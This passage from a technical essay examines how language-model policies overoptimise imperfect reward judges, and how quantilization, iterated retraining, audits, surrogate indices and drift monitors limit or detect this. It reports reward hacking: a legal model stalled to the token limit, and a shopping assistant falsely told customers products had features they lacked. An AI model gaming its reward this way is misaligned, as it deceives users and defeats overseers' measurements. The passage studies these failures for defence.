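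Best-of-n also limits how much it can multiply expected harm, because its density, n·u^(n−1), never exceeds n. Choosing the best of 100 drafts therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100, the same limit as for a quantilizer that samples from the top 1%. The quantilizer gets slightly higher scores under that limit. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages 2.51. But the quantilizer has to generate many more drafts to identify the top 1%.

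*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that can stay in any state it chooses. Some states are corrupt, meaning their observed reward is false. The agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward meets a threshold. If the fraction of corrupt states is known, the paper sets the threshold at 1 minus the square root of that fraction, so 1% corruption gives a threshold of 0.9. If at least a tenth of all states meet this threshold, at most a tenth of those can be corrupt. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average true reward of a random pick is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that maximises the observed reward might instead settle in a corrupt state with a true reward of zero.

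Repeated decisions weaken the protection if harm depends on a combination of actions. If the company applies a 0.01-quantilizer separately to each of two replies in a conversation, a harmful pair can become up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as it was without the quantilizer. For ten replies, the factor is 10²⁰. Ranking whole conversations instead keeps the factor at 100, but the company must then generate many complete conversations. If harms add up across separate replies, the total is still at most 100 times as large.

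The bound also does not account for lost benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses a true reward that is the surrogate plus a hidden part. If the hidden part can make an action arbitrarily worse than its score but only slightly better, quantilization gives the best worst-case guarantee. If it can make an action much better but only slightly worse, either imitating the trusted distribution or fully optimising the surrogate gives a better guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

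Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations of driving a car, controlling a hopping robot and playing pinball. They beat full optimisation on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot with q set to 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to approximate the top fraction from a limited set of demonstrations (380 games for pinball), so these results test the practical method more than the theorem.

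### Choosing the limit without outcomes

Two companies could have the same original model, customer messages and judges, yet firm reassurance could help one company's customers and mislead the other's. Judge scores, KL and chi-squared divergence, ensemble disagreement and gradient size would be identical at both. With the same settings, each method that limits optimisation using these measures would therefore produce the same assistant for both companies, even though stronger optimisation would help one and harm the other.

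To choose different settings, the companies would need to know something about outcomes: a limit on θ, the correlation r, or how often the original model causes harm. Published comparisons partly avoid this difficulty. *Correlated Proxies* reports each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and the KL penalties in the ensemble experiments were chosen by final gold score. A company without outcome data can't tune its system this way and should expect smaller gains. *Correlated Proxies* also reports that chi-squared penalties work over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more to such a company than the best results these penalties achieved.

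These methods limit how much of the judge's error can reach customers, but they do not show which replies the judge overrates. If the judge overrates reassurance, a stronger KL penalty or a larger q reduces how much reassurance optimisation adds, but it also reduces the gains in qualities the judge scores correctly.

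## Retraining the surrogate as optimisation proceeds

When a judge overrates firm reassurance, the company has to change the judge, because limiting optimisation does not correct the error. It can do this repeatedly while it trains the policy. It optimises against the judge for a while, samples replies from the current policy, collects new labels for them, refits the judge, and starts again.

The fresh labels have to cover replies from the current policy, because the old ones cover replies it no longer writes. In the length example, the staff compared drafts between 50 and 150 words long, and the judge learned that longer was better. Another 10,000 comparisons in that range would only reinforce that pattern. If, after a round of training, the policy writes replies between 250 and 350 words long, staff who compare them will tend to prefer the shorter ones, because quality in that range falls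 by about 1 for every extra hundred words.

A judge trained only on the fresh labels would make the opposite error. Its straight line would slope downwards, so it would score an empty reply highest, and the policy would shorten its replies until the next labels reversed the slope again. If the company pools the old and new labels, the best straight line is flat, so the judge at least stops favouring longer or shorter replies. A judge that can fit a curve would find the true peak at 200 words.

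### False optima in engineering design

Engineers used this loop long before anyone applied it to language models. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) traces the formal use of approximations in structural design to the 1970s. Engineers needed approximations because accurate evaluations took too long. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) gives the example of a turbine blade. The real test is in a wind tunnel, and designers often simulate the airflow instead, but a three-dimensional simulation can take more than ten hours on a high-performance computer. Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and combine a population of designs and keep the better ones, need many evaluations, and 10,000 of them at ten hours each would take one machine more than 11 years.

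Designers therefore fit a formula that is quick to compute to a limited number of simulated designs, then use it to search for better ones. They can rarely run enough simulations to make the formula accurate everywhere. Even a quadratic in 50 design variables has 1,326 coefficients, so fitting it takes at least 1,326 simulations, or about a year and a half of computing.

Jin warns that a search using only the formula will very likely converge to a false optimum, a design that is best according to the formula but not according to the simulation. The usual remedy is to run the simulation during the search and update the formula with the results. Some designers re-simulate the design that the formula ranks highest in each generation, some re-simulate a random selection, and others re-simulate a whole generation at fixed intervals. A fixed schedule works poorly because the formula's accuracy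 can change a lot during the search, which led to strong oscillation in one study that Jin cites. It makes more sense to adjust how much the search relies on the formula based on its recent accuracy.

### The trust-region rule

The trust-region rule does this by limiting how far each round may move from the current design. In the version by Alexandrov and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate so that its value and slope match those of the true objective at the current design.
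2. Find the design that the surrogate rates best within the permitted distance.
3. Measure the true objective there, and divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.
4. Keep the new design if it is an improvement. Shrink the permitted distance if the ratio is low, and extend it if the ratio is high.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a gain of 10 and the actual gain is 2. The ratio of actual to predicted gain is 0.2, so four-fifths of the predicted gain was error. The new design is still better than the old one, so the designer keeps it. Whether the next step should be shorter depends on the threshold for shrinking. Alexandrov and colleagues give 0.10 as a typical threshold for shrinking the step and 0.75 for extending it, so a ratio of 0.2 would leave the step length unchanged. A more cautious designer might set the shrinking threshold at 0.25, and would then shorten the next step. The manual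 for Dakota, a widely used design-optimisation program, lists both thresholds as user-defined *trust_region* settings.

A low ratio can also be a reason to switch to a more accurate surrogate instead of taking shorter steps, because shorter steps help only when the surrogate gets worse with distance. In the earlier Gaussian example with equal variances, the winning draft's true value averages half its score, so the ratio is 0.5 however strong or weak the selection is.

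To apply the whole rule to the length example, suppose the company starts with 100-word replies, permits a change of 200 words, and can refit the judge's line exactly at each step. The line predicts a gain of 2 from going to 300 words, but the actual gain is 0, so the company stays at 100 words and halves the permitted change. It then tries 200 words, where the predicted gain is 1 and the actual gain is 0.5. It accepts this step and refits the line. The new line is level, so the company stops at 200 words, which is the best length.

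Alexandrov and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the rule leads from any starting design to a point where the true objective is level, which is normally a local optimum. The company can't rely on this guarantee, for two reasons. The first is that the surrogate must have the same slope as the true objective at the current design. If the judge rewards reassurance where reassurance misleads customers, a step towards more reassurance does harm, however small the step. An engineer can often calculate the true slope from the simulation, but the company can't calculate it for customers' problems.

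The other reason is that the proof assumes real outcomes are measured exactly. Suppose the company converts the judge's scores to expected shares of solved problems, and the judge predicts a gain of 10 percentage points from a round of training. The company gives the new policy to 5,000 customers and keeps the old one for another 5,000. Thirty days later, the new policy's share of solved problems is 2 points higher. Chance typically moves such a difference by about a point, so the ratio of actual to predicted gain is 0.2, give or take 0.1, and the company can't tell whether the true ratio is above the 0.10 threshold. Shorter steps make the problem worse, because if the predicted gain is half as large, the company needs four times as many customers to measure the ratio equally well.

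### How much retraining should help in theory

For language models, Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to predict the benefit of retraining. For a single round, the law is R = d (a − b log d), with d = √KL. They made two simplifying assumptions: that a and b stay the same in every round, and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a total distance d. Each round then contributes

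(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)).

Since log(d/k) is log d − log k, the k rounds together give

R = d (a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds b d log k compared with a single round over the same distance d. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 20, one round reaches about 8.0 and four rounds reach about 13.6.

| Rounds | Distance per round | KL divergence per round (nats) | Predicted gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
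| 1 | 20 | 400 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 19.1 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 24.7 |

The improvement comes from the shape of the curve, which is steepest at the start. With these coefficients, the policy gains an average of 0.68 per unit over the first 5 units of distance, but by 20 units it is gaining only 0.20 per unit. Each retraining puts the policy back on the steep part. The improvement doesn't come from avoiding a decline, because a single round would not peak until d was about 55. The formula also implies that with k rounds, the peak is k times as far out and k times as high.

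The table also shows that the formula can't hold for large k. Every doubling of the number of rounds would add another 2.8, without limit, even though the policy ends up no further from where it began. Gao and colleagues say the result holds only up to some maximum number of rounds, because the law breaks down at very short distances. They also point out that retraining does not reduce the regressional error reflected in a, since a freshly trained judge still makes random errors.

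The assumption of constant coefficients also requires each new judge to be as accurate about its own policy's replies as the first judge was about the original model's. Most of the surrogates used to derive the law were trained on 90,000 comparisons, so if every round needed as many new ones, four rounds would take 360,000. Gao and colleagues left testing several rounds to future work.

### Four rounds of retraining in practice

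Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their surrogate reward models had 70 million, and the gold model that supplied the labels had 7 billion. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

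| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Newest only, an equal sample from every round, or all pooled | Pooling all labels was best |
| Reward model | Newest only, a combination of all models' scores, or an average of their parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Original policy, previous round's policy, or a blend | The original policy was most robust |

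Retraining helped. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL divergence for every way of combining labels, as long as each round started from the original policy.

The runs that used only the newest labels give the clearest evidence that the labelled answers should come from the current policy. Their first and fourth reward models each learned from 1,000 instructions, but the fourth withstood optimisation much better. The two models differed in which policy had written the answers they were trained on.

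Pooling did better still, but by the fourth round a pooled reward model had four times as many labels. When Wolf and colleagues drew an equal sample from every round and kept the total at the original size, pooling did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from having more data, not from mixing rounds. The first reward model may also have been unusually weak, since its 1,000 comparisons fell below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. A company that starts with a well-trained judge may see a smaller improvement from its first retraining.

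The gains shrank with each round and mostly levelled off after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every combination of choices. In the best setup, the average surrogate and gold scores had moved close together by then. But their full distributions still diverged as the policy moved far from its starting point, which a company would miss if it tracked only the averages.

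When the reward models were small, combining old and new ones worked less well than pooling labels. With larger surrogates of 160 million parameters, using the mean or the lowest of all the models' scores worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. This could matter to a company that has kept its old reward models but not the comparisons used to train them.

### Why damaged policies are hard to repair

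The choice of starting policy mattered most. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy writes nearly the same reply every time, so even a good new reward model has few better replies to reinforce. Starting from a blend of old and new policies gave better results that improved steadily, but it could not restore the runs that had degraded most.

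The b d log k prediction assumes that each round starts where the last one ended, so the distances add up. Resetting the policy breaks this assumption because each round starts from the original policy again. If a and b had stayed the same, as the formula also assumes, every round would have ended with the same score. The improvement that Wolf and colleagues measured must therefore have come from better coefficients, meaning that their later reward models were more accurate over the whole path from the original policy.

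This does not refute the prediction, because the experiment did not meet the formula's conditions. The formula assumes a single run divided into short stages, with a new judge introduced before the old one has gone far wrong. Wolf and colleagues gave every round a full-length run, and many of those runs went past the peak before the new labels arrived. Continuing from a policy that had stopped earlier might have worked much better, and they recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't reset. But the company seldom knows where the peak is, so resetting is the safer choice. Resetting uses extra computation, limits how far the policy can eventually move, and requires the company to keep a copy of the original model.

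Further rounds of retraining may never produce a surrogate that stays the same after the company optimises against it and refits it. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a surrogate, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the surrogate causes only a small change in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slight change in the judge can give a completely different reply the highest score. For example, the straight-line judge that used only the newest labels would keep sending the policy back and forth between long and short replies.

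### Signals that the surrogate needs retraining

An obvious signal is the correlation between score and outcome on the policy's current replies. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tracked this correlation in *Better Call Reward* while training an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their surrogate rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, but the model learned to keep writing until it reached the 256-token limit.

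The rolling correlation between surrogate score and correctness ended at −0.02, which indicates a useless surrogate. But the surrogate had never been informative, so the correlation hovered around zero for the whole run and could not have shown when to retrain. A falling correlation also isn't always a bad sign. In the Gaussian example, it falls among the top-scoring drafts while their quality keeps rising.

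Sahoo and Shenk therefore also compare gains over time:

regret gap = gain in surrogate score − α × gain in true reward.

The factor α puts the two rewards on the same scale. It was estimated from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that the rewards moved together during that period. The gap ended at 1.10, meaning the surrogate had risen about 1.1 units more than the true reward could account for. The two rewards were barely related to begin with, so the value of α doesn't mean much, and the gap is a less useful warning than it would be in a healthy system.

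Another of their diagnostics measured how lawyerly an answer looked, using the same three features as the surrogate. It failed outright, rising from 0.84 to 0.98 as the answers became useless. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be independent of the surrogate it monitors. The experiment had only one training run, but this conclusion hardly depends on the exact figures.

When the surrogate's score is a probability, the company can use a simpler signal, the average score of the policy's replies minus the share that succeeded. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured this gap while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The reward came from a judge that estimated, without seeing the reference answer, the probability that an answer was right. The researchers checked all 25,600 training answers against the answer key but did not use the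 results in training.

The gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps, so the judge's scores were slightly too low and the policy had not learned to exploit the judge. A steady gap does little harm in this kind of training, because each update depends on how an answer's score compares with the average for the same problem. The policy's test accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training on the answer key. Retraining the judge would have gained almost nothing here, and retraining it on a fixed schedule would have wasted labels.

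In a separate run on problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. Gaming does not seem to be the cause, because the judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the gap to a calibration fitted to problems of mixed difficulty, and they propose refitting it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. A gap that is large from the start may therefore only require refitting the calibration. If the gap keeps widening on the same kind of problem, the policy is probably finding replies that the judge overrates, and it would be better to collect new labels for those replies. These results come from one run per reward, and the researchers' own company built the judge.

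In mathematics, every answer could be checked immediately. The company has to wait 30 days to learn the gap for its current policy, so a loop based on outcomes can complete at most about 12 rounds a year. Support staff can compare a thousand new drafts within days, which makes their comparisons the obvious source of fresh labels, provided the labels record the right thing.

### What fresh labels record

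Every experiment with gold models assumes that new labels are correct. This is roughly true in engineering, because each round goes back to the detailed simulation. When the company's staff read two drafts and pick one, they are predicting which would help the customer more, and the drafts influence that prediction. Retraining on such labels can therefore reduce B − B* but not B* − C, the error in what the comparisons record.

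Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the full details of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The true objective was the value of the customer's decision:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

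The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings customers gave straight after each conversation. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose but the value of their decisions fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two of the three products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none did.

The researchers trained another version on hindsight feedback. A language model simulated the customer's purchase and what the customer would discover afterwards, and the evaluator gave a rating only after seeing this outcome. The evaluators in training were also language models, but the researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

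| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Liang and colleagues did not retrain the surrogate in rounds, but the first row shows that retraining it on more immediate ratings would not have corrected it. These ratings are fresh labels from real people for the current policy's own output, and they are marginally higher for the misleading assistant than for the honest one. For the misleading assistant, they also had no significant correlation with the value of the decision.

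The company could borrow the idea by showing its staff a simulated outcome for each of two drafts before they compare them. A simulator would predict what the customer would probably do in response to each draft and whether that would fix the fault. Liang and colleagues stress that the simulated outcome must not depend on the assistant's claims, for instance because the simulator is never given the conversation. Its input should include the fact that the customer restarted the router and what was wrong with it, but not the reply's claim that restarting would work, so that confident wording can't make the outcome look better.

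They argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the assistant has no incentive to distort a prediction that it can't influence. That is right about persuasion, but the assistant still influences what customers do, so training can favour actions whose results the simulator overrates. The shopping task largely avoided this problem because a table of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable. A customer's technical fault is much harder to simulate, and if the simulator overrated factory resets, the company would train an assistant that recommends them to everyone.

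## Correcting a surrogate with late and scarce outcomes

Simulated outcomes inherit the simulator's errors, so the company still needs some real ones. Suppose it can't tell from its records whether a customer's problem was solved or the customer gave up, and can find out only by telephoning. The judge scores every reply, but the company can afford only a few hundred calls a month, each made 30 days after the reply. That is too few outcomes to train a new judge, but enough to correct the estimate of the share of problems solved that the company gets from the old judge's scores.

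### Auditing a random sample

The correction takes four steps:

1. Pick replies at random and find out, 30 days later, whether each customer's problem was solved.
2. Use some of these audited replies to fit a map f from the judge's score to the chance of a solved problem.
3. Apply the map to all the unaudited replies and average the results.
4. On the audited replies, average the actual outcome minus the predicted one, and add this average error to the estimate.

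With N unaudited replies, n audited ones, and an outcome of 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one,

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(score) + (1/n) Σ (outcome − f(score)),

where the first sum runs over the unaudited replies and the second over the audited ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced corrections of this kind. On average, the second term equals the true share solved minus the average prediction, so the predictions cancel and only the true share remains. This holds however bad the map is, provided that the company fits it on different replies from those it uses to measure the error. A map tested on its own training data can have an average error of exactly zero and still be wrong about everything else.

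Suppose the company sent 10,400 replies and audited 400. The map predicts that 80% of the 10,000 unaudited replies solved the problem. It also predicts 80% for the audited replies, but only 71% of those solved it. The corrected estimate is 80% + (71% − 80%) = 71%.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(outcome − f)/n.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.45, the second term gives a standard error of 0.45/√400, or about 2.2 percentage points. The first term adds almost nothing because N is so large. The true share is therefore probably between 67% and 75%.

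In this example the company would have learned nearly as much by ignoring the judge. The audits alone also give 71%, and their standard error is 2.3 points, since outcomes that are 1 in 71% of cases have a standard deviation of 0.454. The correction removed the judge's bias, but the judge's predictions contributed hardly any precision. They contribute more when they track which replies succeed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the formula that multiplies every prediction by a weight λ. It stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable choice guarantees a variance no larger than that of the audits alone. With the best λ, the variance is that of the audits alone multiplied by

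1 − ρ² × N/(N + n),

where ρ is the correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Correlation ρ | Number of plain audits that 400 corrected audits are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 438 |
| 0.5 | 527 |
| 0.7 | 756 |
| 0.9 | 1,809 |

This is the correlation over all replies, so a judge that only separates easy messages from hard ones helps here, even though it doesn't help in choosing between two drafts.

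The correction works because the company selects the replies to audit at random. Suppose it replaced the calls with an emailed survey, and 30% of customers with solved problems answered but only 10% of the others did. With a true share of 71%, the survey would show 88% solved, and the correction would move the estimate up by 8 points instead of down by 9. The company can audit some kinds of reply more often than others, as long as it sets the probabilities itself and weights each audited reply by the inverse of its probability of being audited. According to a theoretical result from 2026, auditing the cases the judge is least certain about is no better in the long run, for estimating an average, than auditing at a fixed rate.

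### Predicting a late outcome from early measures

Audits don't shorten the 30-day wait, but the company could compare two assistants sooner by using what customers do in the first few days. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of a late outcome, called the surrogate index. The method fits this prediction on past records, which contain the early measures and the late outcome but not the treatment. It then applies the prediction to an experiment that records each person's treatment and early measures but not the late outcome. The estimated effect is the difference in the average index between the experiment's two groups.

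For example, suppose the company's only early measure is whether the customer writes again within two days. In past records, 80% of customers who didn't write again had their problem solved, compared with 40% of those who did. The share of customers who write again is 30% with the old assistant and 20% with the new one. The index is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68% for the old assistant and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72% for the new one, so the estimated gain is 4 percentage points.

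The calculation is valid if three conditions hold:

- Chance decides which customers get which assistant, at least among customers with the same known characteristics.
- Among customers with the same characteristics and early measures, the outcome doesn't depend on which assistant they got. This is the surrogacy condition, from work by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. In causal terms, the change under test must affect the outcome only through the early measures.
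- The early measures predict the outcome equally well in the past records and in the experiment.

To see where the conditions enter, write the share solved under assistant w as

Σ P(measures = s | w) × P(solved | s, w),

summed over the possible early measures s. The experiment supplies the first factor. Surrogacy removes w from the second, and the third condition allows the company to fill it in from past records.

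The new assistant might instead discourage follow-up messages by telling customers firmly that nothing more can be done. Perhaps only 70% of the silent customers would then have had their problem solved. The true share of solved problems would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%, so the index would show a gain of 4 points when the real effect was a loss of 4. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. The best-known case is a trial of heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

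Adding early measures makes the condition more plausible, because less of the effect can bypass them. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the condition can fail even when the measures carry the whole effect. For example, customers who are good with technology may seldom write again and may fix their own faults. Part of the gap between 80% and 40% then reflects who the customers are, and the index overstates what the company gains by reducing follow-up messages.

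Surrogacy can't be tested with the two separate datasets alone, so Athey and colleagues checked it in a job-training experiment at four California sites where the late outcomes were known. They hid Riverside's long-term results and the other three sites' treatment assignments. An index built from employment in the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, with a 35% smaller standard error. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed such checks for particular kinds of programme.

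The index has a smaller standard error because it ignores variation in the outcome that is unrelated to the early measures. This precision can mislead the company, because if surrogacy fails, the estimate will be biased despite its narrow confidence interval.

### Early measures at Netflix and Google

Large online platforms have run enough experiments to test whether decisions based on early measures agree with later results. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results in 200 experiments at Netflix, which tested 1,098 changes to its personalisation algorithms. Their index used only the outcome itself, a daily average for each member, from the first 14 days.

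They report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure overstates how well the index performs, because 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, and a rule that never found an effect would have agreed with all of those. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. If 21% of the 63-day results were significant but only 13.5% of the index's were, the two methods must have disagreed at least 7.5% of the time.

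Comparing launch decisions is more informative. For every 100 changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, it would have launched 65 based on the index, plus about 17 others. None of the changes it would have launched based on the index had a significantly negative effect at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed launches, and that the shorter cycle could allow up to 300% more. This assumes that extra experiments cost little and are as promising as the existing ones.

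The comparison was also fairly easy, because the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average and both results come from the same members. A group that happened to be unusually active would shift both results in the same direction. The company's judge score is not an early measurement of the 30-day outcome, so it should be expected to do worse.

Practitioners broadly share Netflix's experience. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most from 15 online platforms. Participants agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that an outcome's early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. The exceptions included changes to content quality. When Facebook turned off its penalties for clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, their activity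 was higher after one month but lower after two years. When it sent others only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. A change that makes replies more pleasing but less useful is more like these exceptions than like an ordinary Netflix experiment.

Google's researchers studied which early measure to choose. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score a measure by the correlation between its observed effect in an experiment and the true long-term effect:

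quality = (correlation between the true effects) / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the measure's true effects).

The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best measure depends on the size of the experiment. For example, complaints might track the company's long-term results well, with a true correlation of 0.9, but be noisy because they are rare. The judge's score might have a true correlation of only 0.6 but be much less noisy.

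| Measure | True correlation | Quality with 10,000 customers | Quality with 100,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 0.9 | 0.40 (noise ratio 4) | 0.76 (noise ratio 0.4) |
| Judge's score | 0.6 | 0.54 (noise ratio 0.25) | 0.59 (noise ratio 0.025) |

The company should use the judge for small experiments and complaints for large ones.

The true correlation has to be estimated from past experiments, but directly correlating their estimated effects gives the wrong answer. Active users score high on most measures, so a group that contains more of them by chance will seem to improve on all those measures. Sigerson and colleagues note that the same pattern appears in fake experiments, where analysts reshuffle the users and no treatment has any effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues removed this shared noise with a statistical model fitted to 307 experiments on a recommendation system. *Evaluating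 Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix also used past experiments, adopting a new proxy metric after checking launch rules based on the old and new metrics against 123 earlier tests.

Few companies have hundreds of long experiments. Learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many experiments as the index has components. A handful is still enough to check an existing index. The workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

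### Checking that a calibration carries over to a new policy

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies the surrogate index to language models that judge other models' replies. It replaces the surrogacy condition, which a company can't test without outcomes, with a weaker condition that the company can test with a few outcomes.

The calibration starts with replies from the existing policy that have both a judge score and a trusted label. It assumes only that a higher score never predicts a worse outcome. Suppose equal numbers of replies were audited at each of four scores, and the shares that solved the problem, from the lowest score to the highest, were 50%, 64%, 60% and 80%. The drop from 64% to 60% breaks the assumption, so the method, called isotonic regression, replaces both with their average, 62%. The recommended version first combines the score with the reply's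 length, since judges often favour long replies whatever their quality.

A new policy may write replies for which this map is wrong, even if customers send exactly the same messages. The test uses an identity:

true average = average prediction + average error,

with all three averages taken over the new policy's replies. The calibration therefore gives the right average for a new policy exactly when its average error there is zero. The researchers recommend labelling 50 to 200 of each new policy's replies and testing whether the average error differs from zero. If it does, the company should recalibrate on the new policy's replies or decline to quote a figure for it.

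The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a model told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted labels. The results are averages over a range of sample sizes and shares of labelled replies.

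| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated, with length |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a policy's average (scale 0 to 1) | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| Pairs of policies ranked correctly | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| 95% intervals that contained the true value | 0% | about 95% |

Calibration improved the estimated averages far more than the rankings. With few labels, the calibration map is itself uncertain, and intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true value only 15 to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to about 95% by refitting the map on 2,000 random resamples of the data and adding the average-error correction.

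With labels for 5% of the base policy's replies and the full set of prompts, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. That cost excludes the tests for each new policy. Also, four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful policy, which should be easy to rank last.

The test passed the three ordinary new policies and rejected the unhelpful one, whose replies the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31. An error that large is easy to detect. The company's errors have a standard deviation of 0.45, so 50 audits would estimate the average error with a standard error of about 0.06, and a policy overrated by 0.09 would often pass. Detecting an average error of 0.09 four times out of five takes about 200 audits.

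Errors can also cancel out. If the judge overrates replies about billing by 10 points and underrates replies about repairs by 10, the average error may be zero until the mix of messages changes. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the error separately at different score levels and for different groups.

A shift in the overall success rate causes a similar problem. In a separate experiment, good answers made up 30% of the calibration data but about half of the test data, and the calibrated estimate was 14 points too low. An older method had almost no bias on the same data. It estimates how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones, then works backwards from the total pass rate to the share of good answers. But when that share was the same in the calibration and test data, the older method had several times the error of the calibrated estimate, because the older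 method reduces every score to pass or fail.

The biggest limitation for the company is that the experiments use labels from GPT-5 instead of real outcomes. GPT-5 labels a reply in seconds, without anyone sending it to a customer or waiting 30 days, and any mistake it shares with the judge counts as correct. To test a new policy against real outcomes, the company would have to use it with some customers for a month. Reweighting old replies by how likely the new policy would be to write them would avoid that trial, but in these experiments it ranked only 37 to 47% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The old policy seldom wrote the kinds of reply typical of the new ones, and the estimates of how likely each policy was to write a given reply were unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan could not separate the effects of these two problems.

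### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Suppose the average judge score drops by 5 points one week. The assistant may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. Many judges are commercial models that the provider can update without notice, so the company can't assume that its judge has stayed the same.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores them repeatedly. The replies and their labels stay the same, so if the gap between score and label changes, the judge must have changed.

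It is hard to tell when the gap has moved by more than chance. Monitoring teams commonly run an ordinary significance test on the most recent data every time a new score arrives. In one of Li's two datasets, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each test is another opportunity for a fluke. In Li's method, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and, before each rescoring, bets part of the money that the gap has moved in a particular direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £100 is at most one in 100, however often the team checks. Five scoring criteria and two directions require ten gamblers, so if the alarm sounds when any of them reaches £100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 10%.

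A second monitor tracks the assistant's scores for a decline. If the anchors trigger an alarm before this monitor does, or within a set number of replies afterwards, the change is attributed to the judge. If only the second monitor triggers an alarm, the change is attributed to the assistant.

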